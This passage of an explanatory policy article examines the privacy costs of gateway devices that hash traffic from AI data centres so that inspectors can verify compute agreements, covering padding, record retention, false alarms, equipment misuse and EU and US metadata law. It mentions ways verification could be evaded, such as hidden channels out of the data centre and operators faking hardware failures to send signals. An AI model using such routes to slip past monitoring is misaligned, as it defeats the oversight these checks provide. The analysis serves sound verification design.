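- **Add the filler later.** The gateway could add it after the device has hashed the message. This should not open a hidden channel out of the data centre, because the gateway would receive nothing from the AI chips except what the device had already recorded.
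- **Choose the filler jointly.** The prover's and verifier's computers already generate shared random numbers to overwrite packet headers. They could use the same method to set the length and content of the filler, and an audit could then check it.
- **Make every message the same size.** If the filler were all zeros, the verifier could predict it exactly, and an eavesdropper would learn nothing from the size of a message. Equal-sized messages also gave the best protection in the padding tests, though they add the most traffic.

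Removing all randomness would also make it easier for the verifier to guess the text behind a hash. Unpredictable details, such as exact times and random filler, make guessing harder. Without them, each hash would have to cover more text to stay hard to guess, so each audit would reveal more text.

### Keeping the text behind the hashes

A hash reveals almost nothing, but the verifier can use it only if the prover can later produce the text behind it. Cost would hardly limit what operators keep. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of answers would fill up to 1,260 petabytes, about 45,000 large hard drives. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and according to Cankaya the taps would add less than 0.01%. The storage estimate is deliberately high, and compression and better formatting could reduce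 it by several orders of magnitude.

Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, especially if nothing looks wrong. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to search old records with newer software, because a cheat would then have to evade future detection methods as well as current ones. Deleting records after a few days would prevent this, so the operator would have to keep people's conversations for as long as the threat of discovery is meant to last.

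A rule that requires storage, even for a few days, may override the option some AI companies give customers to have none of their data kept. A hospital or law firm might then have to stop using the service or store its own records. Baker and colleagues also suggest storing data in the customer's own country to limit which governments could demand it.

Exempting people with little data would also reduce privacy, because someone would have to check the identities of a sample of these users to make sure that a large customer was not posing as many small ones.

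As a compromise, the operator could keep only a random sample of its records, but the verifier should choose the sample only after the operator has committed to the whole day's records. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator who learns about each choice immediately might change later computations in response. With 3,200 checks a day, the operator would keep about one answer in five million if each hash covered a single answer. Cankaya's later searches would no longer be possible, and the operator would still hold every record for one day.

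Even if the text were deleted, the verifier would still have its hash and could use it to test guesses about the exact text, although finding the text this way would be impractical if the hash covered enough text.

### When a check fails

When a hash doesn't match a record, the verifier can't tell why from the mismatch alone. Cankaya writes that the cause could be an attempt to cheat, a memory error caused by a cosmic ray, or a mistake by the inspection software. Cheating would be easy if the verifier accepted every excuse, but the agreement would soon collapse if it treated every fault as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants tests before deployment to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

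Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate that one unexpected hardware failure occurs for every 50,000 hours of chip use. A cluster with 200,000 chips would then have about 96 failures a day, and each could interrupt someone's answer. An operator could fake a failure to send a signal, so the verifier has a reason to investigate failures. If inspectors opened the record each time, they would read about 35,000 interrupted computations a year, nearly all from honest operation. Cankaya and colleagues propose looking for suspicious failure rates instead, which does not require opening each conversation.

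Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for ambiguous findings, and these differ greatly in what they cost users:

| Response | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|
| Ask the operator to explain | Small, if the explanation concerns equipment |
| Investigate one site or activity more intensively | More users' records enter the audit |
| Let the tests reveal more, or let people inspect the declarations | Potentially large |
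| Switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation | None directly, but users lose the service |
| Impose a partial penalty | None directly |

The right-hand column is an inference, since Baker and colleagues rank the steps by how far they escalate a dispute, not by their effect on users. Judged by its effect on users, a temporary shutdown has an advantage because the burden falls on the operator. Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases because of the economic damage. An operator facing a shutdown might also prefer to hand over customers' conversations, so an agreement would have to limit what the operator can offer as well as what the verifier can demand.

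### Misuse of the equipment

Taps that copy traffic for governments already exist. As evidence that the technology is mature, Cankaya notes that about 100 US service providers use one supplier's equipment to comply with the federal wiretapping law. Such systems attract attackers. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied, among other things, information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders.

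Unlike a wiretap, the gateway device sends out only hashes, and the prover can check every one. The archive would be a more tempting target because it holds readable text from everyone who used the service.

Misuse also depends on what the device can do. Cankaya recommends fixed-function hardware that reads only packet headers and never interprets the content. A government could not easily repurpose such a device to search conversations. Programmable equipment would be easier to adapt to new rules, but also to new kinds of surveillance.

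In their paper on the gateway device, Cankaya and colleagues mention a more intrusive use of the device, which could reword users' questions while keeping the meaning, to stop anyone from sending hidden instructions into the data centre. They leave this for future research because it might make the service worse. The device would also have to process the meaning of what people write, which fixed-function hardware avoids.

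Even the basic design handles some metadata. To replace packet headers without breaking connections, the device needs a table of open connections with the addresses at both ends. Depending on where the tap sits, these addresses may belong to the company's own gateway rather than to users. The design does not require the device to keep an entry after the connection closes, so an agreement could require it to delete the entry then.

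Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing, vetting the taps thoroughly and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Limiting it to large-scale computing would reduce the number of monitored facilities, but the largest data centres, which serve the most people, would still be monitored.

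### Who may keep traffic metadata

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 restricts who may record traffic data, which can include the time and volume of a communication, according to its recitals. Article 5 requires member states to prohibit anyone except the users from tapping or storing communications and the related traffic data, unless the users consent or the law authorises it. Article 6 requires providers of public communications networks and services to erase traffic data or make them anonymous once the data are no longer needed for transmission, with exceptions such as billing.

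EU law would limit when a government could make operators log every packet. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net that a state may order providers to keep everyone's traffic data only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time and open to review by a court or independent body. Supporters of an AI treaty might argue that advanced AI is such a threat, but a permanent log would be hard to reconcile with the time limit.

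It is unclear whether a company that runs a chatbot counts as a communications provider under the Directive. If it does not, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to records that relate to identifiable people. The GDPR requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and keep them no longer than necessary. An archive kept so that inspectors can apply future rules would conflict with both principles unless a law set out the archive's purposes in advance.

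US law is more permissive. A 1986 statute requires a court order to install a device that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", with exceptions such as a provider's own maintenance. To get the order, law enforcement has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, a much lower bar than for a wiretap. The statute's definition of such a device excludes the contents of communications and does not mention packet size or timing.

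That distinction between content and metadata suits telephone calls better than chatbots. The length of a call reveals little about what people said, but the sizes of unpadded tokens can reveal the topic of an answer and sometimes its words. A log that the law treats as metadata could therefore expose information that police would normally need a warrant to read. These laws would also be hard to enforce against a foreign inspectorate that stored its log abroad. Negotiators would have to write the limits into the agreement itself, including who may see the log, for what purpose and when to delete it.
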